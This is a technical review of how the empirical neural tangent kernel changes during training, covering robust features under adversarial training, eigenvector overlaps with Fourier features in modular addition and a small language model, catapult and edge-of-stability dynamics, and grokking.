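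The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and looked similar across architectures. For one car image, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked like noise. Since a network in the kernel regime learns features with large eigenvalues first, it learns robust features before non-robust ones.

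The metric G helps explain this order. The slope of f⁽ⁱ⁾ along a unit direction u is at most

|vᵢ · y| √(u · G(x)u) / √λᵢ

so for the same share of the labels, an eigenvalue 100 times smaller allows a slope ten times as steep. The earlier pair of examples with a cross-entry of 0.8 had eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. Giving the pair opposite labels allows a slope three times as steep as giving them the same label, because the function has to change a lot between two inputs that the kernel treats as similar. This is only an upper limit, and a feature with a small eigenvalue can still be flat.

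Tsilivis and Kempe discarded the fragile features and built kernel models from the robust ones alone, but could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. A fixed kernel from standard training therefore seems insufficient for achieving both. The next question is how training on perturbed images changes the kernel.

### The kernel under adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the training images with perturbed versions, recomputed as the network changes. Tsilivis and Kempe compared it with standard training in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and found each perturbation by taking repeated small gradient steps. They tracked the eNTK's kernel distance, its size, and the share of the sum of its squared eigenvalues that came from the 20 largest.

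Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel's direction changed quickly at first and then more slowly, as in Fort and colleagues' experiments. The direction changed more under adversarial training, but the change slowed much earlier, and the kernel stopped growing after a few epochs. Under standard training, the kernel kept growing and ended orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues held a larger share under adversarial training. Results on MNIST were similar.

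Tsilivis and Kempe interpret the larger share as a greater reliance on robust features. That is plausible, but they established the link between large eigenvalues and robustness for fixed kernels under standard training. They did not test the robustness of the individual eigenvectors in the adversarially trained network.

The difference in size is harder to interpret. By the first-layer bound, a smaller kernel puts a tighter limit on the input gradient if ‖W‖ and the inputs stay the same size. However, multiplying a network's output by 10 multiplies its kernel by 100 and its input gradient by 10, without changing any classification or the size of the perturbation needed to flip it. For a two-class network, that perturbation size is estimated by dividing |f(x)| by the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, so the factor of 10 cancels. Part of the kernel's growth under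 standard training may just be due to growing outputs.

Their kernel also used the current batch of training images. Under adversarial training, these images change along with the network, so a change in the kernel can come from either the images or the network. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) computes one kernel on clean images and another on perturbed images after every epoch, for standard training and three adversarial methods. The clean-image kernel compares training methods more directly, provided the images are the same at every checkpoint.

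## Finding learned features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Tsilivis and Kempe could only guess by eye what their kernel features detected, such as the dominant colour of a car. Checking such a guess requires a network whose features are already known. Lin therefore started with networks trained on modular addition, because other researchers had already worked out how these networks solve it, and later studied a small pretrained language model. Lin's study first appeared in 2025 and was last revised in May 2026.

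### Why an eigenvector can be a feature

A feature here means a property of the input that the network detects. On a dataset, it can be written as a list with one number per example, such as 1 where the next word is a noun and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvector of the eNTK for a single output also has one number per example, so the cosine between the two measures how well they match.

The score Σ u(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) extends an eigenvector u to any input x. On an example from the dataset, the score is λu(x), because Ku = λu. The score also equals ∇f(x) · Jᵀu, the rate at which the output at x changes when the parameters move along Jᵀu. An input therefore has a high score when its output responds strongly to that parameter change.

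Lin studies the leading eigenvectors because kernel regression with a trained network's kernel can sometimes approximate the network, although nobody yet knows in general when it does. When the approximation holds and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, keeping only their eigenvectors should preserve most of the prediction, provided the labels y lie mostly along those eigenvectors. The labels matter because an eigenvector u with u · y = 0 adds nothing to the prediction, however large its eigenvalue.

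### The overlap score

Comparing eigenvectors with features one at a time fails when several eigenvalues are equal, because rotating their eigenvectors within the space they span gives another valid set. Suppose the features are two perpendicular unit vectors, q₁ and q₂, and the software returns (q₁ + q₂)/√2 and (q₁ − q₂)/√2. Every cosine between a feature and an eigenvector then has an absolute value of about 0.71, although the eigenvectors span the same plane as the features.

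Lin therefore compares whole subspaces. For k eigenvectors uᵢ and m feature vectors qⱼ, with each set perpendicular and of length 1, the score is

overlap = Σ Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ)²

In the example, each of the four terms is 1/2, so the overlap is 2, which is the maximum. In general, the maximum is the smaller of k and m, and k random directions over N examples have an average overlap of km/N.

### Modular addition and its Fourier solution

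Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 20 + 15 = 6 modulo 29. A wave of frequency k over the number a is cos(2πka/p) or sin(2πka/p). For p = 29, the 14 distinct frequencies give a Fourier family of 28 waves. There is one such family for each of a, b, the sum a + b and the difference a − b.

A network can solve the task by giving each candidate answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

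with the sum over frequencies. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so 14 frequencies give 14. For every wrong answer the cosines add up to −1/2.

Lin's multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes f(x) = W₂(W₁x)², where each of its 512 hidden neurons squares its input. The input consists of two one-hot codes, one for a and one for b, each a list of 29 numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In a solution that Gromov published in 2023, each neuron has one frequency and adds cos A and cos B, where A is 2πka/p plus a phase and B is 2πkb/p plus another. Squaring the total produces the product

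2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The phases of the output weights make the sum waves from different neurons reinforce one another and the difference waves cancel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote among the neurons.

### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors

Lin trained the MLP with squared loss on 70% of the 841 pairs of numbers. The trained network's kernel has two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, and their overlaps with the Fourier families, out of 28, are:

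| Block | Input waves | Sum and difference waves | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input block | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Sum-difference block | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The random scores agree with the formula, since 56 × 28 / 841 is 1.86.

The input block matches almost perfectly, but this is not evidence of learning, because Lin found the block already present at initialisation. Lin traced it to the one-hot inputs. The first-layer kernel contains the factor x · x', which counts how many of the two input numbers a pair of examples shares.

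The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model, because its kernel is just x · x'. On the 841 pairs, that kernel has a constant eigenvector with eigenvalue 58, followed by 56 eigenvectors with eigenvalue 29. All other eigenvalues are zero. The 56 eigenvectors span all functions of a alone and of b alone that average to zero. Every such function is a sum of waves, so the overlap with each input family is exactly 28. A linear model would therefore score slightly higher on this measure than the trained network, even though it cannot learn modular addition.

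The input block also contributes nothing to fitting the labels by kernel regression on all 841 pairs. For any a, exactly one value of b gives the answer c, so a alone carries no information about whether c is correct, and u · y is zero. But the network needs waves over a and b to form the product, and an argument based on kernel regression does not account for this.

The sum-difference block does require training. A neuron with random weights multiplies an arbitrary function of a by an arbitrary function of b. With the averages removed, these products span 28 × 28 = 784 dimensions. A neuron with the same frequency for both inputs produces only products of waves at that frequency. The four products per frequency, 56 in total, span exactly the sum and difference families. The block therefore indicates that the neurons have come to use matching frequencies for a and b.

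Half of that block consists of difference waves, which cancel in the output of Gromov's solution. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can therefore be a pattern that the network computes internally but that does not appear in its output.

A high overlap also doesn't prove that the network represents sums as waves. The 28 sum waves span every function of a + b that averages to zero, so a network that stored the sum in a lookup table could have the same overlap. Lin recovered individual waves by sorting the directions in each block by smoothness, which is how little their values change when the inputs go up by one. But sorting the space of all functions of a this way yields waves whatever the network has learned.

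Extending a direction to new inputs offers a way to interpret it without a list of known features. Lin took directions that the sorting had matched to single frequencies over b. Starting from a random input, Lin changed it step by step to raise its score along one of these directions. For a direction of frequency k, the input developed k peaks across the 29 entries that encode b. Someone who didn't know the Fourier solution might have guessed it from these inputs, but only after choosing the right directions within the block.

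### When the sum waves appear

In the run with p = 29, the MLP fitted its training data first, and then its accuracy on held-out pairs jumped around epoch 90. The eigenvalues of the sum-difference block separated from the rest of the spectrum at about the same time. Lin saw the same order of events for p = 19, 23 and 31.

The eigenvectors changed more gradually. Sum and difference waves were visible in them well before the jump and became clearer afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, dated February 2026, concluded that nothing special happened to the eigenvectors at the transition. The version Lin presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports that the overlap rises over training and rises fastest near the onset of grokking. Both can be correct, because an overlap that rises smoothly can still rise fastest at some point. The timing does not establish whether the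 change in the kernel caused the generalisation.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. In their MLP for modular addition, Fourier structure kept emerging in the eNTK after training accuracy levelled off. Their theory tracks u · Ku for a fixed wave u, a quantity that does not depend on which eigenvectors the software returns.

### A transformer that uses two frequencies

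A transformer gives a sharper test, because it learns only a few frequencies and these differ from run to run. In Lin's main run, a one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs used frequencies 1 and 12, according to a Fourier transform of its embedding matrix. Two frequencies are enough for the task, because with equal weights the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.38.

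Lin computed the layerwise eNTKs and compared their leading eigenvectors with waves at two frequencies. The input waves here are cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, and the maximum overlap is 4. The sum waves at these frequencies span only four of the 28 dimensions of functions of a + b, so a high overlap with them is evidence for these particular waves, which a lookup table would not favour.

| Layer | Eigenvectors | Input waves | Sum waves |
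|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, value and output weights | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| MLP input weights | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| MLP output weights | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| MLP output weights | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Random vectors scored at most 0.16. The order also fits the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in such transformers in 2023, in which the network first represents a and b as waves and then combines them into waves over the sum.

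Lin repeated the test with four more random seeds and stopped each run at 4,000 epochs. The last two columns give the overlap as a share of its maximum.

| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Attention, input waves | Unembedding, sum waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 78% | 71% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 63% | 55% |

The overlap falls with test accuracy in both columns, as we would expect if the kernel's eigenvectors follow the learned solution. However, these runs generally lacked clear gaps between eigenvalues, so the spectrum alone did not show how many eigenvectors to include. Lin set this number using the known number of frequencies, which an analyst would not have for an unfamiliar network.

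For some layers, the kernel also adds nothing to principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no gradients. The unembedding's kernel for one output is the dot product of the activations entering that layer, and Lin shows that the kernel of the MLP's output weights is a constant times the dot product of the hidden activations. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are what PCA gives if we don't subtract the mean. We could therefore compute four of the six rows for the main run from the activations alone, including both rows in which the sum waves appear.

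### Toy models of superposition

Earlier versions of Lin's paper included a third small network, which compresses 50 features into fewer hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. When most features are zero in each example, such a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

The eigenvalues of the flattened eNTK dropped sharply at two points. The first drop came when the number of eigenvalues matched the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the second came after 50 eigenvalues. The second drop is hard to interpret because the network has 50 inputs and 50 outputs, so the architecture alone could cause it. An untrained network would be a useful comparison.

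How well the eigenvectors matched the features depended on an adjustable exponent, β. The training loss gave each feature 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so the first feature's weight was about 56,000 times the last's. Lin multiplied the kernel by these weights raised to the power β. At β = 1, which follows from the loss, the leading eigenvectors matched only the heavily weighted features. At β = 0.3, which reduces the ratio between the first and last weights to about 27, they matched nearly all 50 features one to one. The kernel therefore contains information about the minor features, but finding them required a value of β that does not follow from the loss.

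### Grammar in a small language model

Gemma-3-270M has no known algorithm to compare with, so Lin used grammatical labels instead. The data were 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. An automatic tagger labelled the word after each passage with its part of speech and properties such as past tense or plural number. Lin used Lanczos iteration and the reduction from vocabulary to hidden size to compute 25 eigenvectors for a weight matrix in each of the 18 layers.

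Lin measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the feature scores higher than a passage without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For each grammatical feature, Lin compared the best eNTK eigenvector from any layer with the best direction from PCA on the model's activations, using the same number of candidates for both methods. The eNTK had the higher AUROC on 13 of 14 features.

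Three further draws of passages gave 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. Some of the results from these draws, with the eNTK's AUROC before PCA's, were:

| Next word | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Pronoun | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Past tense | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Infinitive | 0.98 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.99 | too few examples |
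| Plural | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Punctuation | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

The advantage averaged about 0.03 over all 41 comparisons in these draws. It was fairly consistent, but the comparisons are not independent, because every draw uses the same model, and labels such as verb, finite verb and past tense apply to many of the same words.

Choosing the best of 25 × 18 = 450 candidate directions for each feature also inflates the scores. If a feature is present in 30 of the 1,024 passages, the minimum for labels other than parts of speech, a random direction has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 450 independent random directions would then reach about 0.67, if a direction can count with either sign. The PCA directions were selected the same way, so selection doesn't explain the eNTK's advantage, but an AUROC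 of 0.76 for a rare feature is less impressive than it looks. Choosing the directions on one set of passages and scoring them on another would remove the inflation.

PCA uses only the activations, while a layerwise eNTK also depends on how the output responds to the layer. The eNTK's higher AUROC suggests that this response carries extra grammatical information. This advantage is natural when the labels describe the next word, because the model's outputs predict the next word. The best eigenvectors in the three further draws all came from layer 11 or later, nearest the output.

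### What better baselines and interventions would add

The last word of the passage is a simple baseline. In one set of passages that Lin prints, nearly all end in "the" or "her" and continue with a noun, so a direction that only detected these two words would get a high AUROC for nouns. Testing the direction only on passages that end in the same word would show whether it detects anything besides the last word.

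A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations with the labels, would give an upper reference point because it measures how much grammatical information a linear method can extract. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares linear probes and PCA with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. In the neutrino model, a single principal component mixed two properties that the autoencoder separated, so beating PCA is a modest standard for a method meant to isolate features.

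Random controls matter even for established methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting labelled concepts. For Gemma, the matching control would be the eNTK of the same architecture with random weights. The input block in modular addition shows how much structure the data alone can give such a kernel.

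None of these baselines would show that the model uses a feature, which requires intervening on the activations. One could find the activation direction that best predicts an eigenvector's score, remove it, and check whether Gemma becomes worse at predicting nouns while its other predictions stay the same. Moving the weights along Jᵀu would not test this, because to first order it changes the outputs in the pattern u by definition.

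Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, intervened in this way on transformers trained on addition modulo 47, choosing five frequencies from the embedding and removing the corresponding waves from the output of the first attention layer. Between the last checkpoint that had only memorised the training data and the first that generalised, the damage from this removal grew by 2.79 bits per example on held-out pairs and by 1.09 bits on training pairs. For scale, a uniform guess among 47 answers has a loss of 5.55 bits. The damage grew more on held-out pairs in all 12 runs.

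This is good evidence that the transformers came to depend on those waves for generalisation. It does not test whether the eNTK can find them, because Yang took the frequencies from the embedding. Repeating the removal with directions from the kernel would test that, as long as random directions were also removed as a control. The control is needed because, in the causal editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, a random version of the autoencoder scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

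## Abrupt kernel change at large learning rates

Most of the kernel changes described so far build up over many training steps. With a large learning rate, the kernel can instead lose most of its size in two or three steps. This happens when the learning rate is too large for the current kernel, so training can succeed only if the kernel shrinks.

### The stability limit for a fixed kernel

Under squared loss with a fixed kernel, each step multiplies the residual along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. It shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ requires

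ηλ < 2

When ηλ is above 1, the error changes sign at every step, shrinking if ηλ is below 2 and growing if it is above 2. At ηλ = 2.2, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so its magnitude is 38 times as large after 20 steps.

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for the whole network, because the loss diverges if even one error pattern keeps growing. The pair of examples with a cross-entry of 0.8 has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the limit is η = 2/1.8 ≈ 1.11. At η = 1.2, the opposed error still shrinks by 24% per step, but the shared error grows by 16%.

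The limit also depends on how the loss is normalised. For N examples and an eigenvalue λ of K = JJᵀ:

| Squared loss | Stable when |
|---|---|
| ½ Σ σ² | ηλ < 2 |
| (1/2N) Σ σ² | ηλ < 2N |
| (1/N) Σ σ² | ηλ < N |

From here on, λ includes this normalisation, so the limit is always 2/η.

### Sharpness and the top kernel eigenvalue

The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on a quadratic loss if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, for the same reason as with a fixed kernel. Under squared loss, the sharpness is close to the top kernel eigenvalue once the residuals are small. Before that, the two can give different limits on the learning rate. At the start of the two-neuron example, the kernel value of 1.25 gives a limit of 1.6, while the sharpness of 1.69 gives a limit of 1.18.

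Under cross-entropy, the kernel can grow while the sharpness falls, because the loss curves less as the predictions become more confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output falls from 0.25 when the correct class has probability 0.5 to about 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured both quantities in a network learning to tell aeroplanes from cars. The top kernel eigenvalue rose throughout training, while the sharpness dropped near the end. The top kernel eigenvalue is therefore enough to determine the stability limit only under squared loss.

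### The catapult mechanism

A real network's kernel is not fixed, so crossing the limit need not be fatal. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out what happens in the two-layer linear network f = u · v/√n, with a single input equal to 1 and target 0. A gradient step changes u by −ηfv/√n and v by −ηfu/√n. Multiplying out gives the exact new output and kernel:

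f' = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ' = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

The slow-training solution of the same network, in which λ² − 4f²/n stays constant, leaves out the η² terms. With η = 1, n = 100, f = 1 and λ = 3, training starts above the limit of 2:

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Loss f²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.99 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −7.0 | 2.79 | 24 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 2.20 | 41 |
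| 5 | −3.4 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 6 | −1.4 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

At first, the output nearly doubles and changes sign at each step, as it would with a fixed kernel. The kernel hardly changes because its change is proportional to f²/n, which starts at 0.01. By step 4, f²/n is 0.83, and the next step cuts the kernel by two thirds. With λ well below 2, the output shrinks towards zero and the kernel settles near 0.18. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because the weights end up in a different, flatter region of the loss.

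The kernel shrinks because the output f keeps changing sign. Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηf/√n and u − v by 1 + ηf/√n, so a step that lengthens one shortens the other, and the next step does the reverse. Lengthening a vector by 50% and then shortening it by 50% leaves it at 75% of its original length. λ is proportional to ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖², so it falls too.

Only the products ηλ and ηf matter in these equations, so the same run also describes a network with λ = 2, the typical value for random initial weights, trained at η = 1.5.

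### Why width does not prevent it, and where divergence begins

The kernel starts to change substantially once |f| reaches about √n. A wider network takes only slightly longer to get there, because the output grows exponentially. If |f| doubles at each step from a starting value of 1, it reaches √n after about 3 steps at width 100 and 10 steps at width a million. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the whole episode occurs within roughly the first 100 steps in practical networks. The infinite-width theorem doesn't rule out this change, because it assumes gradient flow.

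Divergence begins at ηλ = 4, where the change in the kernel turns from negative to positive. Below 4, every step with a nonzero output lowers λ, and λ can't become negative because it is a sum of squares. All the reductions together therefore add up to at most the initial value λ₀. It follows that

Σ f² ≤ nλ₀ / (η(4 − ηλ₀))

with the sum over all steps. In the example the bound is 300. A finite sum means that f must go to zero, and it can approach zero only if λ ends no higher than 2/η.

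When λ is above 4, the kernel and the output make each other grow. If λ starts at 5 instead of 3, the output takes the values −4.0, 15.4, −27.8, −22.2 and 721 over the first five steps, and λ is above 200 by the fifth.

### Catapults in real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the model's two threshold learning rates, 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, on a fully connected ReLU network trained on MNIST and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, both with squared loss. Below 2/λ₀, the top kernel eigenvalue stayed nearly constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss rose and fell within ten steps, and the eigenvalue dropped below 2/η, though in the residual network it first increased. ReLU networks could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀, above the predicted limit of 4/λ₀, while the limit for a tanh network was close to the prediction. Lewkowycz and colleagues had no derivation for the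 factor of 12.

After a catapult, the kernel can be nearly constant again. In a ReLU network trained on 512 MNIST images, a linearised model that started from step 10 matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. In this case, the kernel changed over a short period, and the new kernel described the rest of training well.

The evidence that catapults improve accuracy is mixed. For a fixed number of steps, Lewkowycz and colleagues always found the best accuracy above 2/λ₀, but larger learning rates move the weights further per step, which gives them an advantage in this comparison. When they held the number of steps times the learning rate constant, the wide residual network still did best above 2/λ₀, once they lowered all the learning rates to the same value at the end. A convolutional network did equally well over the whole range, and its accuracy did not correlate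 with the top kernel eigenvalue.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, studied which part of the error grows. They trained two five-layer networks on 128 CIFAR-10 images at learning rates of 6 and 8, above the respective limits of 3.6 and 4.5. The loss spiked along the top five kernel eigenvectors, while the rest of the loss fell almost steadily. The loss can return so quickly to its earlier level because the network keeps what it has learned along the other eigenvectors.

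Each catapult lowers the top eigenvalue, which raises the limit on the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues used this to trigger several catapults in one run by repeatedly increasing the learning rate. The networks ended up training at rates that would have made them diverge if used from the start. Loss spikes under stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, followed the same pattern. Smaller batches produced more spikes because the top eigenvalue varies more from batch to batch, so the learning rate exceeds the limit more often.

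The effect can also occur with losses other than squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a catapult effect for linear classifiers with logistic and exponential loss, under certain conditions on how separable the classes are.

### The edge of stability

A network's sharpness can also start below the limit and reach it during training. Cohen and colleagues found that, under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise as long as it is below 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then stays at or just above 2/η, a regime they call the edge of stability, where the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

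In one run, a network with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, so the sharpness limit, 2/η, was 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the weights oscillated with growing amplitude along the direction of greatest curvature. The loss spiked about 215 steps later and then began falling again. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the network had reached the edge of stability. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

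Training can be very slow if the sharpness must stay below the limit throughout. When Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable on that path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and would take at least 16,622 steps to finish. At η = 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

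Under squared loss, the edge of stability also limits the kernel. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kopitkov and Indelman in which the top kernel eigenvalue rose and then levelled off at 2/η. If two otherwise identical networks train at η = 0.01 and η = 0.02, their normalised top eigenvalues may level off near 200 and 100. A difference in kernel size between two runs can therefore come from the learning rate alone.

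With standard (Polyak) momentum of strength β, the sharpness limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Under stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. Wide or shallow networks and easy datasets show less progressive sharpening, so their sharpness may never reach the limit.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability could be "a never-ending series of micro-catapults". However, the two-layer linear network with target 0 doesn't hover near the stability limit. Its kernel ended at 0.18, far below the limit of 2, and nothing pushed it back up. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such gaps are common in simple models. It constructs a function for which gradient descent does end with a sharpness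 just below 2/η, and proves why.

### Alignment rises when sharpness falls

These episodes also change the kernel's shape. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* measured the uncentred alignment between the kernel and the labels at the edge of stability. The networks were a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer, trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Adding up the paper's figures for successive periods of falling and rising sharpness gives:

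| Network | Sharpness | Steps | Total change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Falling | 12 | +0.057 |
| Fully connected | Rising | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | Falling | 55 | +0.021 |
| Vision transformer | Rising | 240 | −0.010 |

The whole net gain over these stretches came from the short periods in which the sharpness fell.

The paper explains this with a two-layer linear network whose weights start small. After early training, its kernel matrix is approximately

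K ≈ c² G + vvᵀ

where G holds the dot products between the inputs, c is the size of the second layer, and v lists the hidden layer's responses to the training inputs. The outputs are cv, so once they roughly fit the targets y, v points along y and vvᵀ is a label kernel. The sharpness is approximately c² times the top eigenvalue of G, divided by the number of examples.

When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the error grows along G's top eigenvector until it reduces c². Along that eigenvector, a gradient step decreases ‖v‖² by an amount proportional to 2 and increases it by an amount proportional to η times the sharpness, so the increase is larger exactly when the sharpness is above 2/η. The increase comes from the square of the step and is therefore absent in gradient flow. The paper proves that ‖v‖²/c² is higher after the episode than before, provided the loss is no higher and the data have a few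 dominant directions.

A higher ratio moves the label pattern up the kernel's spectrum. Suppose c = 1, G has a top eigenvalue of 4, and the targets lie along another eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 1. The label pattern then has a kernel eigenvalue of 1 + ‖v‖². Raising ‖v‖² from 2 to 4 increases this eigenvalue from 3 to 5, which moves it past 4 and makes the label pattern the kernel's leading eigenvector.

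The timing shows only a correlation, but the paper also tests the proposed cause by removing it. It uses a central flow, which smoothly approximates the average path of gradient descent at the edge of stability by adding a sharpness penalty to gradient flow. Switching off the penalty partway through training led to lower alignment from then on. This supports the view that holding the sharpness down increases alignment, at least in the networks tested.

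Like the kernel's alignment with the labels, the similarity between the network's AGOP and the target's is a measure of feature learning that changes with catapults. In *Catapults in SGD*, reducing the batch size from 2,000 to 5 on a synthetic task raised this similarity from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches also add noise, so the catapults may not account for all of the improvement. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* found that, in a two-layer linear network, large learning rates increased the kernel's alignment much more than the AGOP's, so the two measures can give different estimates of how much a catapult improves the features.

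### In what sense these are phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a point at which a property of a system stops being a smooth function of an external parameter, such as temperature. Such points exist only in the limit of infinitely many variables. Lewkowycz and colleagues show that the two-layer linear network has a phase transition in this sense, with the learning rate as the parameter and the final kernel as the property. The width n must go to infinity while the number of training steps grows as log n, so that the catapult has time to finish. In that limit, the final kernel equals its initial value λ₀ for every learning rate below 2/λ₀ and is smaller above it.

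At learning rates above 2/λ₀, finite-width corrections cannot make the fixed-kernel description accurate. Once |f| reaches √n, all terms in the expansion in powers of 1/n become comparable in size, so truncating the expansion at any order fails. The truncated neural tangent hierarchy has the same limitation.

Training time also follows a power law near the transition, growing as 1/|ηλ₀ − 2|. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 44 steps at ηλ₀ = 1.9 and 458 at 1.99. Lewkowycz and colleagues confirmed the exponent in simulations at width 16,000. Below the transition, though, a fixed kernel gives the same power law, because each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so the power law is weak evidence of a deeper similarity to physical systems.

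At finite width, the final kernel may change smoothly with the learning rate. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes the change as becoming sharper with width and "reminiscent of a phase transition in dynamics". For a real network, "bifurcation" is often more accurate than "phase transition", because it means a change in the kind of long-run behaviour a system shows when a parameter crosses some value, and it doesn't require an infinite limit. For example, a minimum with sharpness λ becomes unstable at learning rate η = 2/λ at any width. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) takes this approach.

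The phase transition is the change in outcome between runs with learning rates on either side of 2/λ₀. Other uses of the term are looser. Fort and colleagues describe the first epochs of a ResNet as a "rapid chaotic to stable transition", which refers to a change over time within one run. The kernel's abrupt fall from 2.20 to 0.71 in a single step also occurs within one run. Pracher and colleagues do compare outcomes between runs in their phase diagram of grokking, which varies the learning rate and the weight decay.

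## The kernel during grokking

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic from part of a table of answers. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced it with a two-layer ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. The network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed close to chance. That accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps.

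The kernel regime may explain why generalisation is delayed in grokking. A network whose kernel has barely changed fits its data as kernel regression with the initial kernel would, and that kernel may suit the task badly. If it does, and the kernel changes only later, the network won't generalise until then.

### Fitting first, learning features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, worked this account out for a small regression problem. The inputs have D independent coordinates, each with variance 1/D, and the target is (β · x)²/2 for a fixed direction β. The network has N hidden neurons, and only their incoming weights wᵢ change:

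f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2

For a wide network at initialisation, the kernel is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x') = x · x' + ε²(x · x')²

Linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/D under this kernel, while most quadratic functions have eigenvalue 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the linear eigenvalues are 200 times as large. The network therefore first fits its training data with linear functions, although the target has no linear part, and the test loss rises. Later the weights turn towards β, which strengthens the kernel's response to the target, and the test loss falls.

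The delay also requires an intermediate amount of data. Kernel regression needs about D² examples to learn a quadratic target, where D is the input dimension, while a network that learns features needs only about D. For D = 100, grokking is possible between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer, the network never generalises, and with more, the test loss falls together with the training loss.

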